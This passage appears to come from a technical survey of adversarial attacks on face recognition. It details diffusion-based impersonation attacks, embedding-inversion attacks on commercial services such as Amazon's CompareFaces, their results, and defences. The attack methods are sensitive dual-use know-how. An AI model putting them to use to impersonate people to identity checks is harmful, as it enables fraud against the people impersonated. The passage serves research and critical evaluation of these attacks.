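*DiffAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the network's weights and, like AMT-GAN, copies makeup from a reference photograph. One fine-tuned diffusion model first removes the makeup from the reference. The difference in CLIP's embedding space from the bare version to the made-up one then describes the makeup more precisely than words could. DiffAM fine-tunes a second model to change the source face in that same direction, while an ensemble of surrogate models steers the result towards the target person. Errors from the altered weights build up over the denoising steps, so DiffAM shortens the process. This suits makeup because a diffusion model sets a picture's layout early and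 its fine colour late.

Fine-tuning a whole network is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

W_new = W + B·A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. If B has four columns and A has four rows, they hold 8,000 weights in total, and the attacker trains only those. LoRA therefore reduces storage and the number of weights to update, but the gradients still have to pass through the network to reach A and B.

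### Adv-TGD step by step

*Adv-TGD* trains a new set of LoRA weights for every pair of source face and target person. The attacker searches over these weights, as a GAN attack searches over latent codes, until they produce one successful adversarial image, and doesn't need them afterwards.

The attack aligns the source face, compresses it into a latent z_src and adds noise at one fixed level:

z_t = √α·z_src + √(1 − α)·ε

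Here ε is random noise and α sets how much of the original image remains. Adv-TGD uses a moderate noise level, which preserves the composition but allows features such as the jawline to change.

The network then predicts the noise. Calling its prediction ε̂, the attack solves the same equation for a clean latent:

ẑ = ( z_t − √(1 − α)·ε̂ ) / √α

The attack generates the face in one pass through the diffusion network instead of the usual tens, so the gradients have to pass through the network only once. A perfect prediction would return the source face, so the attack trains the network to make an error that moves the face towards the target person's.

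A mask M limits the change to the face:

z_blend = M ⊙ ẑ + (1 − M) ⊙ z_src

The mask covers the area around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, along with the pixels that most affect the surrogates' similarity scores. Its soft edges help hide the join. The decoder turns the blended latent into a picture, the surrogates compare it with the target person, and the gradients flow back through the decoder and the network to the LoRA weights. When the search ends, software pastes the face back into the original photograph. Blending methods that preserve fine edges from the original would ruin the attack at this point by restoring the source person's features.

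Adv-TGD combines five losses. The denoising loss compares the predicted noise ε̂ with the added noise ε inside the mask. An accurate prediction returns the source face, so this loss works against the others and keeps the image realistic.

The identity loss uses each surrogate's threshold τ_k and its similarity score s_k between the picture and the target person:

L_id = (1/K) Σ max( 0, τ_k + Δ − s_k )

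Once a surrogate's score passes its threshold by the margin Δ, it stops contributing, and the search concentrates on the rest. AMT-GAN's loss, by contrast, keeps rewarding higher scores on surrogates that already accept the image. The margin also allows for some drop in similarity on the unseen recogniser.

The direction loss looks at how the embedding has moved. Let f, e_src and e_tgt be a surrogate's embeddings of the generated face, the source face and the target person. Then

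L_dir = 1 − cos( f − e_src, e_tgt − e_src )

is small when the embedding has moved from the source towards the target. Its stated purpose is to discourage superficial shortcuts, but the geometry gives it a second effect. All three embeddings lie on a sphere, and a straight line from e_src through e_tgt meets the sphere again only at e_tgt. The loss therefore reaches zero only when the face's embedding coincides with the target's. For two people at right angles, an embedding that follows the shortest path between them has a direction loss of about 0.29 near the start and 0.08 halfway along. So this loss goes on pulling towards the target after the identity loss has switched off.

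The source-suppression loss penalises similarity to the source person when it exceeds a set level. This loss matters most to a user hiding from a tracker, but impersonation rates don't measure its effect.

For the text loss, the vision-language model LLaVA generates a short description of the target person's face. This text guides the diffusion network, and late in the search a CLIP-based loss also favours pictures that match the text. The description is meant to keep attributes such as hair and glasses consistent. But one published description mentions a square face, blue eyes and a straight nose, so the text must also push the visible face towards the target's features.

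Removing any one of these last three losses lowered the measured success rate. On a subset of CelebA-HQ photographs, with IR152 as the attacked recogniser, the full method succeeded 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% without source suppression, 86.2% without the direction loss and 87.8% without the text loss. The paper doesn't give the size of the subset, so the smallest of these differences may not be meaningful.

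The choice of mask mattered more. A mask based only on the surrogates' gradients gave 77.5%, one based only on facial landmarks gave 87.5%, and no mask gave 88.5%. The full method took 88 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, about twice as long as the version without a mask.

### Results for each recogniser

*Adv-TGD* reports an average ASR of 85.90% over four recognisers and two datasets. To attack each recogniser, it used the other three as surrogates, and each threshold was set at a nominal FMR of 1%. The 1,000 source faces in each dataset shared five target people. As in the GenAP tests, the attack images were apparently compared with the same photograph that had guided the attack.

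The table gives the FFHQ figure first, then the CelebA-HQ figure. The P3-Mask attack adds noise to pixels, and Adv-CPG, from 2025, generates customised portraits that impersonate a target. The bottom row comes from a later paper, DiffAttack.

| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3-Mask | 71.0% / 71.3% | 82.8% / 80.9% | 56.2% / 58.4% | 68.6% / 67.6% | 69.58% |
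| CLIP2Protect | 50.6% / 46.2% | 83.9% / 78.5% | 43.7% / 41.3% | 74.0% / 71.4% | 61.20% |
| Adv-Diffusion | 49.4% / 51.3% | 79.3% / 79.2% | 29.9% / 33.9% | 65.5% / 68.7% | 57.14% |
| DiffAM | 65.2% / 62.1% | 87.6% / 87.0% | 63.0% / 61.1% | 86.9% / 82.0% | 74.49% |
| Adv-CPG | 75.3% / 77.0% | 91.0% / 88.7% | 62.8% / 63.5% | 89.9% / 88.0% | 79.65% |
| DiffAIM | 82.2% / 80.6% | 91.0% / 90.4% | 68.2% / 64.1% | 94.2% / 93.1% | 82.85% |
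| Adv-TGD | 88.8% / 90.6% | 94.6% / 94.8% | 63.4% / 63.4% | 95.4% / 96.2% | 85.90% |
| DiffAttack | 87.7% / 89.5% | 93.5% / 93.7% | 62.6% / 62.6% | 94.2% / 95.0% | 84.86% |

Almost all of the progress since DiffAM has been on three of the four recognisers. Between DiffAM and Adv-TGD, the success rate averaged over the two datasets rose by 26 percentage points on IR152 but by only about 1 on FaceNet, where DiffAIM still does best. FaceNet has a different network design from the other three, so an attacker targeting it has no closely related surrogate, whereas an attacker targeting IR152 has two that are fairly closely related. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better use of what related recognisers have in common. If so, an average over these four recognisers would overstate how well the attack works on an unfamiliar one.

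Flux-Guard, tested separately, shows the same pattern. On CelebA-HQ it reached 85.4% on IR152, 98.5% on IRSE50 and 99.5% on MobileFace, but 62.9% on FaceNet. Its average across the four models fell from 86.5% on CelebA-HQ to 75.6% on LADN, the makeup dataset.

Wang and colleagues also tested identification, using a gallery that held another photograph of each source person and photographs of four target people. The target was the nearest match in 58.5% of searches on average, but in only 46.6% on IR152. Many images that pass the verification threshold must therefore still be closer to someone else in the gallery, possibly the source person the method is meant to protect, since Flux-Guard has no loss term that reduces similarity to the source.

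### Image quality and commercial scores

Adv-TGD's images have a structural similarity of 0.981 to the originals, the highest in its comparison, versus 0.886 for DiffAM and 0.805 for Adv-Diffusion. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when pixels differ less on average, was 28.18 decibels. Its FID was 25.90, slightly worse than Adv-Diffusion's 22.58.

The mask inflates the first two scores because everything outside the face comes from the original photograph and counts as a near-perfect match. If the mask covered a third of the picture, an overall structural similarity of 0.981 would mean about 0.94 inside it. The scores can also miss changes that people would see. When Ahmadieh and Karimian moved their Adv-TGD attack to FLUX.1, the images had rougher skin but scored slightly higher on both PSNR and structural similarity.

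Ahmadieh and Karimian also found that most of the energy in the changes was at low frequencies, which correspond to broad shapes such as the jawline, with little in fine noise. That would help explain why the attack transfers between recognisers, since they are more likely to respond similarly to the shape of a jaw than to faint pixel patterns. It also means the attack changes features people use to recognise each other.

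The evidence from commercial services is limited. *Adv-TGD* plots Face++ confidence scores for 100 pairs from each dataset but gives no success rate at any threshold. Liu, Lau and Chellappa report average Face++ scores for DiffProtect of 62.8 out of 100 on CelebA-HQ and 58.0 on FFHQ. Wang and colleagues also report averages rather than success rates for Face++ and Aliyun.

### DiffAttack and its surrogates

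In *DiffAttack*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) simplify their earlier attack. The new version uses the same base model, a single noising step and LoRA weights for each pair, with the identity, direction and source-suppression losses. It drops the mask and the text loss, and edits the whole image. Its average attack success rate (ASR) is 84.86%.

DiffAttack gives two conflicting descriptions of its surrogate models, which affects how many of its results measure transfer. Its description of the threat model leaves out the attacked recogniser each time, so the surrogates for attacking MobileFace, for example, are FaceNet, IRSE50 and IR152. The introduction and the section on losses instead name a fixed set of IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace. If that set produced all the results, only the two for FaceNet, 62.63% on both datasets, would be query-free, and the other six would be white-box.

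The results don't settle the question, but they slightly favour the first account. FaceNet's low rate is consistent with the fixed set, but FaceNet also resisted Adv-TGD, which left out the attacked recogniser. The attack fooled IR152 87.7% of the time, and it should have done better if it had IR152's gradients.

A more serious problem is that DiffAttack's eight success rates are all Adv-TGD's rates multiplied by the same number, about 0.98785. For example, 88.80% becomes 87.72%, and 96.20% becomes 95.03%. The other six also match to two decimal places. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, and Ahmadieh and Karimian don't explain it. Until they do, the 84.86% can't count as independent confirmation of the earlier result.

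DiffAttack's comparison tables also leave out Adv-TGD, although the paper cites it. Adv-TGD has the higher success rate on every recogniser and better scores on all three measures of image quality. DiffAttack's FID is 27.58, its PSNR 24.54 and its structural similarity 0.961. For several competitors, the PSNR scores in the two papers also differ by 1 to 1.8 decibels, but the FID and structural similarity are identical.

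The two papers draw opposite conclusions about masks. *Adv-TGD* reports a PSNR of 23.54 and a structural similarity of 0.958 for editing the full image, and says that this severely distorts the background. DiffAttack's scores are similar, but Ahmadieh and Karimian now present full-image editing as the way to blend the face naturally into its surroundings and say that masks often leave visible halos. A test with human viewers could have decided between the two views, but neither paper includes one.

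DiffAttack reports Face++ scores for only a few example pictures. Two of its images scored 76.6 and 76.1. Adv-Diffusion scored 78.4 on one face in the same set, and the noise attack TIP-IM scored 75.7 on another, so these examples don't show a clear lead for DiffAttack.

### Does diffusion itself improve transfer?

*DiffProtect* provides the best evidence for diffusion. Liu, Lau and Chellappa replaced its diffusion autoencoder with a GAN-based one and kept the attack's formulation the same. The table shows impersonation rates for CelebA-HQ, then FFHQ.

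| Generator | IRSE50 | IR152 | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN autoencoder | 33.0% / 21.3% | 16.5% / 20.0% | 41.1% / 21.2% |
| Diffusion autoencoder | 60.7% / 36.5% | 37.5% / 33.1% | 62.0% / 34.0% |

The diffusion version leads in every column, by 13 to 28 percentage points. But the two autoencoders have different latent spaces, so the same limit on how far a code may move can allow a much larger change to the face in one than in the other. The comparison doesn't include the size of the edits. It also omits success rates on the surrogates, so the diffusion search may have been better at fooling the surrogates without producing images that transfer better.

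Diffusion looks less effective when complete attacks are compared. In the *Adv-TGD* table, CLIP2Protect, which uses StyleGAN, beats Adv-Diffusion by 4 points on average, and P3-Mask, which uses no generator to draw the face, beats both. Wang and colleagues also found CLIP2Protect ahead of Adv-Diffusion. On CelebA-HQ, CLIP2Protect averaged 61.9%, DiffProtect 58.5% and Adv-Diffusion 56.8%. On LADN, CLIP2Protect led the other two by 11 and 18 points respectively.

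Outperforming AMT-GAN doesn't prove the opposite, because AMT-GAN's results vary between re-tests about as much as SemanticAdv's did. Its success rate against IR152 on CelebA-HQ is 10.4% in *Adv-Diffusion*, 35.1% in *Flux-Guard* and 41.9% in *DiffProtect*.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also ran an ordinary momentum attack on pixels, using the same split between surrogate and attacked recognisers. It changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Averaged over four recognisers and two datasets, it succeeded 54.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for Adv-Diffusion. The difference in realism was much larger. On CelebA-HQ, the pixel attack's FID was 79.4 and Adv-Diffusion's was 15.5. When 27 participants chose the best of three adversarial images, they picked Adv-Diffusion's 65.6% of the time, the pixel attack's 22.6% and AMT-GAN's 11.8%. The participants judged realism and general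 quality, so their choices don't show whether the source person remained recognisable.

Larger edits raise the success rate but reduce image quality. When the attacker lets the model change more of the picture, Adv-Diffusion's success rate rises from 60.6% to 66.6%, but its FID on FFHQ worsens from 18.1 to 45.5. In a test against IR152, removing the rule that weakens the pushes over time raised success from 53.4% to 71.1% and FID from 15.3 to 62.4. That gain of almost 18 points, with the same generator and surrogates, is nearly three times Adv-Diffusion's average lead over the pixel attack.

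DiffProtect shows the same trade-off in the shape of the face. Without a constraint on shape, its search can change a square face into a heart-shaped one like the target's. Adding a loss that preserves the position and outline of the facial features lowered the attack's average success rate on CelebA-HQ from 72.2% to 61.9%. At least some of the attack's strength must therefore come from making the source person look more like the target. This resemblance helps against any recogniser, but a person looking at the picture would also notice it.

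The design of the loss can matter as much as the generator. With the same generator, Flux-Guard's rule for adjusting attack strength raised the success rate from 46.5% to 62.9% on FaceNet and from 75.5% to 85.4% on IR152. The effect on IRSE50 was small, and the paper gives two different figures for it.

More advanced generators don't reliably produce attacks that transfer better either. Adv-TGD's success rate was 91.0% with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 87.5% with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 83.5% with FLUX.1, the newest of the three. The move to FLUX.1 required other changes to the method, so the generator may not be the only cause of the drop. Ahmadieh and Karimian noticed that large networks such as FLUX.1 tend to fool the surrogates by adding fine static to the picture. A generator should prevent this kind of overfitting, but it can return because the attacker changes the generator's weights,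 so the network is no longer limited to faces that the original could have drawn.

None of these papers reports results for a single surrogate. DiffProtect uses two and most of the later attacks use three, so the contribution of the ensemble is unknown. *Adv-TGD* does not test its losses on StyleGAN codes or pixels. Running those tests with the same surrogates, and limiting all versions to equally visible changes, would show how much of the 85.90% depends on diffusion.

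## Building a matching face from embeddings

The diffusion attacks above search for each adversarial face separately, using a surrogate's gradients to guide every step. An attacker who knows which embedding they want can instead generate the face directly with an inversion model, which is trained in advance to turn a recogniser's embeddings back into faces. Kim and colleagues combine such a model with a short calculation that picks the embedding.

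### From an embedding back to a face

NbNet, an early inversion network, came from research on stolen data. A recognition system stores an embedding for each enrolled person. It can't hash embeddings like passwords, because two photographs of the same person never produce exactly the same numbers. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) asked whether a thief could turn stored embeddings into faces that the system would accept.

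NbNet expands an embedding, layer by layer, into a picture. Mai and colleagues ran public photographs through the recogniser, recorded the embeddings and trained the network to recover each photograph from its embedding. They added faces generated by a GAN to have enough examples. Training requires the recogniser's outputs but not its weights or gradients.

NbNet rebuilt faces from FaceNet embeddings of LFW photographs. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the rebuilt face matched the photograph behind the embedding 95.20% of the time, but matched another photograph of the same person only 58.05% of the time. This gap is a reason for caution about the results for GenAP and Adv-TGD, whose tests apparently compared each attack image with the photograph that guided it.

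Newer inversion models produce much more realistic pictures. *Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) adapts Stable Diffusion, which is normally guided by the output of a text encoder, to generate pictures of a person from an ArcFace embedding alone. According to *Arc2Avatar* (2025), which builds on the model, Arc2Face feeds the encoder a fixed sentence in which the face embedding, padded with zeros from 512 numbers to 768, replaces a placeholder word. The pictures are 512 by 512 pixels, and the model can generate many different ones of the same person from one embedding.

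Inverting the target's own embedding gives a face that looks like the target. Kim and colleagues want a face that looks like somebody else, so they have to move the embedding before inverting it, but not too far.

### Projecting onto a smaller sphere

Kim and colleagues assume that faces with a shared attribute, such as being male, fill a lower-dimensional "attributed subsphere" within the sphere of all embeddings in 512-dimensional space. The equator is a subsphere of a globe in the same sense. Starting from a woman's embedding, the attack finds the nearest point on the "male" subsphere, just as going due north or south from a city leads to the nearest point on the equator. The inversion model then draws the face for that point. If the assumption holds, the picture shows a man whom the recogniser may still accept as the woman.

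To locate a subsphere, they collected between about 41,000 and 2.1 million photographs per attribute and ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the embeddings. PCA finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first k directions, b₁ to b_k, each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For a target person's embedding x, the projection is

p = Σ (x·b_i) b_i

and dividing p by its own length puts it back on the sphere. The cosine between x and this new point is simply the length of p, which is the square root of the sum of the k squared values (x·b_i)².

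Its typical size follows from a symmetry argument. Suppose x points in a random direction in d dimensions, and choose the coordinate axes so that the first k are the directions b₁ to b_k. The d squared coordinates of x add up to 1, because x has length 1, and no axis is special, so each averages 1/d. The first k therefore add up to k/d on average, and the cosine is usually close to

√(k/d)

With k = 128 directions and d = 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity is √(k/d) = √0.25 = 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. To reach a threshold τ, the attacker needs at least d·τ² directions. For τ = 0.342, that is 512 × 0.117, or about 60.

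Sixty is a minimum, since the average target then only just reaches the threshold and roughly half the targets fall below it. Kim and colleagues used 100 in their attacks, for which the formula predicts a cosine of 0.44. The distribution they derive implies a standard deviation of about 0.03, so almost every random direction would pass 0.342. The open recognisers in their tests had even lower thresholds, between 0.18 and 0.24.

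The projection can move x a long way and still produce a match, because strangers' embeddings are nearly at right angles and recognisers can therefore use cosine thresholds far below 1. This allows a face to match when it shares only part of a person's embedding. At a cosine of 0.5, the projection has kept only a quarter of x's squared length.

### Proof and conjecture

The proof covers only the geometry. For a direction chosen uniformly at random and any fixed subsphere, the squared cosine of the angle between them follows a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2, whose mean is k/d. Real face embeddings aren't spread uniformly over the sphere, but in simulations with real photographs, the distance to random subspheres agreed well with the formula. Subspheres built from faces were closer to the embeddings than random ones for every k that Kim and colleagues tried. Their printed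 examples score 0.45 to 0.68 on the attacker's own recogniser, all above the predicted 0.44.

Kim and colleagues first conjecture that attributed subspheres exist: for some attributes, an efficient method can find a subsphere where nearly every point corresponds to a face with that attribute. To test this, they mixed pairs of principal components, inverted the results and looked at the faces. They conclude that the conjecture is true, which is too strong for a visual check. Gender and race mostly persisted across the mixtures, but some faces in the subsphere for children under ten looked too old, and hats also caused trouble. When they used an inversion model based on StyleGAN, almost every face resembled a white man, whatever the attribute. They suspect that this model doesn't suit recognisers that compare embeddings by angle. Whatever the cause, the attribute visible in the picture depends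 on the inversion model as well as the embedding.

Their success rates are a better test of the conjecture. When the attack had full access to the recogniser and used the "Asian" subsphere, all the faces that NbNet generated for LFW targets matched, yet the ASR was 83.45%. The ASR also requires the chosen attribute, so the missing 16.55% must be faces that the attribute classifier didn't label as Asian. For the "White" subsphere, the ASR was 99.74%. The conjecture therefore seems to be a good approximation for some attributes and a rougher one for others.

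Inverting the k directions gives k reference faces. An attacker who can't see the target person's embedding may still be able to get the unseen recogniser's similarity score between the target and each reference face, and these scores locate the target relative to the references. The second conjecture is that, for some set of reference faces, mixing their embeddings in the same proportions in any well-trained recogniser and inverting the result gives a face of the same person. This would let the attacker carry the target's position from one recogniser to another.

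Kim and colleagues tried this with 10,000 random sets of scores, using two recognisers to produce pairs of faces and a third to compare them. With references from an attributed subsphere, almost all the pairs matched. Randomly chosen faces made less reliable references, and pictures of random pixels hardly ever worked. This is good evidence for those three recognisers, but the conjecture covers every well-trained recogniser and every set of scores. If we take the conjecture literally, the few pairs that didn't match already rule out this set of references.

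### Results on Amazon's service

Without queries, the attack relies on ordinary transfer. The attacker computes the projection with one local recogniser, generates the face and hopes that the unseen recogniser also accepts it as a match. This is still a surrogate attack, but it uses the surrogate's embeddings, whereas the earlier methods used its gradients.

The table gives success rates against Amazon's CompareFaces with NbNet as the inversion model. The first figure in each cell is for the default threshold of 0.8 and the second for 0.99. The correction is a matrix of similarity scores between the reference faces.

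| Photographs and attribute | No queries | 100 scores, no correction | 100 scores, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, male | 47.96% / 7.06% | 71.75% / 1.49% | 91.45% / 5.95% |
| LFW, female | 23.80% / 2.33% | 60.19% / 0.82% | 86.46% / 4.51% |
| FairFace, male | 0.01% / 0% | 69.33% / 0.41% | 93.87% / 13.70% |
| FairFace, female | 0% / 0% | 57.93% / 0.78% | 91.00% / 12.33% |

The query-free attack failed almost completely on FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, gender and age. Kim and colleagues write that transfer attacks there "were not performed at all except for one case", which presumably means that only one succeeded. They attribute the failure to recognisers disagreeing most about the kinds of faces that are rare in training data. White faces make up more than three quarters of LFW and of a widely used training set, but less than a quarter of FairFace. An ordinary gradient attack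 on pixels also transferred poorly on FairFace. It fooled its own recogniser 99.8% of the time on both datasets, but it fooled another recogniser 87.6% of the time on LFW and 5.3% of the time on FairFace.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the same method, also without queries, succeeded on FairFace 65% to 84% of the time for the two gender attributes against open recognisers. Those recognisers may have the same gaps in their training data as the attacker's. Amazon's may have learned from more varied faces, or its default threshold may be stricter for such faces, but Kim and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish these two possibilities.

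An attacker can largely solve the problem at the default threshold by using scores from the service. This also requires a one-off calibration, in which 4,950 comparisons fill a correction matrix. The matrix is needed because inversion is inexact and the reference faces overlap slightly. Without it, success at the default threshold was 58% to 72%. Even these lower rates may depend on the pairwise scores, which Kim and colleagues also use to interpret Amazon's confidence values.

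Queries do not always improve the attack. On LFW at the 0.99 threshold, the query-free attack with the male attribute did slightly better than the attack that used scores and the correction. Against Tencent's face comparison service, the query-free attack with the "White" attribute succeeded on LFW 91.56% of the time at the lower of two thresholds, compared with 81.78% for the attack that used scores. On FairFace, the query-free attack again failed almost completely.

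Arc2Face was less effective than the older NbNet, so a more realistic image evidently isn't always a more faithful inversion of the embedding. With scores and the correction, Arc2Face succeeded 67% to 84% of the time on Amazon at the default threshold.

The attacker still needs a local recogniser with an inversion model, although Kim and colleagues say that their attack removes the need for transferability and open-source surrogates. The scores only give the target's position in embedding space, so the inversion model has to generate the face. The scores do remove the need for the local and attacked recognisers to agree about the target. On two open recognisers, using scores and the "Black" subsphere, the attack generated a match for 61% to 92% of random-pixel images, at thresholds chosen on LFW. Human-visible resemblance can't explain those matches, because the target images didn't show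 a person.

Kim and colleagues also report that faces generated from their own selfies earned verification badges on several dating apps, but they give no success rate.

### The comparison with a diffusion attack

For comparison, Kim and colleagues chose a recent method that still searches for each image with surrogate gradients, described in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (Salar, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Purification here is a diffusion network's tendency to undo adversarial changes while denoising.

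Salar and colleagues counter this in two stages. They first adjust the inputs that normally represent an empty text prompt, using a separate input for each denoising step, until the network accurately reproduces the user's photograph. They then fix those inputs and change the picture's latent to make the picture more similar to the target person according to three surrogate models. The adjusted inputs help the network keep fine details, including the adversarial ones. A second loss preserves the structure of the face by comparing the network's self-attention maps, which record how it relates parts of the picture to one another. Without that loss, the attack succeeded more often, but the images were less realistic.

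On the usual four open recognisers and two datasets, the method averaged 79.17%, slightly ahead of DiffAM's 77.88%, and its FID of 15.3 was much better than DiffAM's 26.1. For dodging, Salar and colleagues use an AI-generated face as the target instead of a real person's. This protected 85.0% to 90.2% of images, depending on the recogniser, compared with 62.8% to 93.5% for CLIP2Protect.

Kim and colleagues used the method for the opposite purpose, altering AI-generated faces to match 500 people from CelebA-HQ. The ranges below cover five attributes.

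| Attack on CompareFaces | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Salar and colleagues, no queries | 29.86% | 3.41% |
| Kim and colleagues, no queries | 22.2% to 62.8% | 1.2% to 6.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, 100 scores per target | 92.0% to 99.2% | 8.6% to 41.0% |

Kim and colleagues' query-free attack averaged 35.5% across the attributes at the default threshold and 2.5% at the strict one, so neither it nor Salar and colleagues' method has a clear lead. Kim and colleagues' attack had a harder task because its faces also needed the chosen attribute, but Salar and colleagues' method was used outside its intended purpose, by researchers with a competing method. The method in the bottom row does much better because it has access to scores.

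It is also unclear which photographs these figures refer to. An appendix table is supposed to repeat the test against a second photograph of each person, but all its figures are identical to those in the main comparison, which is unlikely for two separate tests. NbNet's drop from 95% against the same photograph to 58% against a different one suggests that the choice of photograph could matter a great deal.

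### Mitigations and their costs

Kim and colleagues suggest either withholding scores, which may not be legal in Europe, or adding noise to them, which makes decisions less accurate. They expect noise to make the attack no more effective than ordinary transfer, but don't test how much noise that would take. Neither defence affects attacks that don't use scores.

Two other proposals follow from the requirement that k be at least d·τ². Doubling the embedding to 1,024 numbers would raise the minimum at a threshold of 0.342 from 60 reference faces to 120. This would require more training, computation and storage, and the minimum might rise less than the formula predicts if real faces don't spread into the new dimensions. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would require 128 references with the usual 512 numbers, but on an existing recogniser a higher threshold rejects many more genuine pairs.

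Kim and colleagues therefore trained a prototype to work with a threshold of around 0.3 to 0.4 instead of 0.2. They changed the training loss to place each person's photographs closer together in the embedding space and to spread information more evenly over the embedding. When the attribute requirement was ignored, the generated faces matched their targets on LFW only 2.5% to 15.5% of the time with the prototype, compared with 97% to 100% with two ordinary recognisers.

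The higher threshold doesn't fully explain this drop. Even at 0.4, the formula requires only 82 reference faces, and the attack had 100. The new loss may have arranged the faces so differently that the scores no longer transferred to the attacker's recogniser, in which case the second conjecture failed. An attacker with a local recogniser trained in the same way might do better, but Kim and colleagues don't test that or report how many genuine pairs the prototype rejects.

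They also tested existing robust recognisers, four trained on adversarial images and one certified against small pixel changes. The table gives results for LFW at an FMR of one in 1,000.

| Recogniser | Genuine pairs accepted | Attack with scores | Attack without queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four adversarially trained models | 13% to 52% | 0% | 0.2% to 12% |
| One certifiably robust model | 84% | 76% to 91% | 12% to 39% |

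The adversarially trained models stop the attack, but they reject about half of genuine users or more. At their most accurate thresholds, they accept 60% to 88% of genuine pairs and 7% to 17% of pairs of different people, and the query-free attack then succeeds 4% to 83% of the time. Queries usually help the attack, but against these models it does worse with them than without. Kim and colleagues think this is because the models' similarity scores are distributed so differently from those of the attacker's recogniser that they mislead the attack.

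The certified model accepts more genuine pairs but gives little protection against the attack that uses scores. Its guarantee covers small changes to an existing photograph, whereas the inversion model generates a new face.

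## Success rates on unseen and commercial recognisers

Kim and colleagues' query-free attack succeeded against Amazon's service 35.5% of the time on average at the default threshold and 2.5% at the stricter one. The threshold can therefore matter more than the choice of attack, and many published success rates come from thresholds far more lenient than an identity check should use.

### Thresholds in attack papers and in practice

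Ahmadieh and Karimian measure DiffAttack's success at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100, a threshold many recent papers on impersonation also use. At that threshold, about 100 of every 10,000 pairs of unrelated people match without any attack, compared with about one at an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

The second rate, an FMR of 1 in 10,000, is the highest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) allows for checking a face against a claimed identity. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also require that no more than 1 in 100 genuine pairs be rejected. The earlier FMR limit was 1 in 1,000, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

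NIST also runs a continuing evaluation of face recognition algorithms, with more than 350 entries. Its default FMR for comparing pairs of photographs is one in a million, Biometric Update reports. At that setting, an algorithm that ranked 112th in one category of border photographs rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs. The best entries in 2020 rejected 0.25% to 0.35% of genuine pairs, at an FMR of one in a million for visa photographs and one in 100,000 for mugshots, Biometric Update reported. Those pictures were taken carefully, so the error rates would be higher for holiday photographs.

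DiffAttack's threshold allows 100 times as many false matches as the NIST guidelines and 10,000 times as many as the evaluation's default. The default is only a convention for comparing algorithms, and a photo-sorting app can reasonably accept more false matches than a bank.

Shamshad and colleagues used a cosine similarity of 0.167 as IR152's threshold for an FMR of 1 in 100. If strangers' scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 0.072. This gives rough thresholds of 0.27 for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and 0.34 for 1 in a million. An attack image that scores 0.25 would pass the first threshold but fail the two stricter ones. The real thresholds for those stricter rates are probably higher still, because relatives and lookalikes produce more high scores than a bell curve predicts.

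The identity losses of DiffAttack and Adv-TGD may make this drop steeper, because they switch off at or just above the surrogates' lenient thresholds. After that, only the direction losses move the face towards the target. An attacker could aim for a closer match, but would probably have to change the face more.

Researchers could set a stricter threshold with the faces they already have. A typical attack test has 1,000 source faces, which form 499,500 pairs, and about 50 of these would falsely match at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. LFW's standard test has only 3,000 pairs of different people, too few to measure that rate. Measuring an FMR of 1 in a million would need a larger collection.

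### Photographs, targets and goals

The nominal FMR may not hold for the photographs in the test, as the CLIP2Protect experiments showed. In the DiffAttack comparison, unaltered faces matched their targets 4.3% of the time on average, and more often than the nominal 1% in seven of the eight tests. Correcting for these existing matches makes little difference for the strongest attacks but matters more for those with low success rates. Adv-TGD's average success rate was 85.9%. If every face that matched before the attack still matched afterwards, Adv-TGD produced a match for about 85.3% of the other faces.

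The small number of target people could explain part of the excess. In the DiffAttack and Adv-TGD tests, each of the five targets accounts for 200 of the 1,000 pairs in a dataset, so one who is unusually easy to match can move the overall success rate by up to 20 percentage points. The usual margin of error for 1,000 independent attempts, about 3 points, is therefore too small.

Success rates also depend on the mix of people tested. Recognisers confuse people of the same sex and similar age more often than randomly chosen strangers, and an impostor can look for a target who resembles them. NIST requires the FMR for each demographic group to be no more than 25% worse than the overall rate, at one fixed threshold. Ahmadieh and Karimian write that earlier attacks often fail when the source and target differ in gender or demographic group, but their results table doesn't separate such pairs from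 the rest.

A lenient threshold raises the success rate of impersonation but lowers that of dodging, because dodging succeeds only when the recogniser fails to match the face to its true identity.

Searching a large gallery requires a much lower FMR per comparison. NIST allows at most one in 1,000 such searches to return a wrong person. With a million people in the gallery and roughly independent comparisons, the FMR would have to be about one in a billion.

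### Results side by side

The table gives a representative result from each main study, grouped by threshold. The last row is from *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which tested an impersonation patch on commercial services. Where a study used several datasets, the figure is for one of them.

| Study | Surrogate | Unseen recogniser | Goal | Threshold | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, Adv-Attribute | IR152, MobileFace | FaceNet | Impersonation | FMR 1 in 100 | 31.9% |
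| Shamshad and colleagues, CLIP2Protect | IR152, IRSE50, MobileFace | FaceNet | Impersonation | FMR 1 in 100 | 41.7% |
| Li and colleagues, TCA² | IR152, IRSE50, MobileFace | FaceNet | Impersonation | FMR 1 in 100 | 42.3% |
| *Adv-TGD* | IR152, IRSE50, MobileFace | FaceNet | Impersonation | FMR 1 in 100 | 63.4% |
| Ahmadieh and Karimian, DiffAttack | IR152, IRSE50, MobileFace | FaceNet | Impersonation | FMR 1 in 100 | 62.6% |
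| Yang and colleagues | ArcFace | FaceNet | Impersonation | Best accuracy on LFW | 65.2% |
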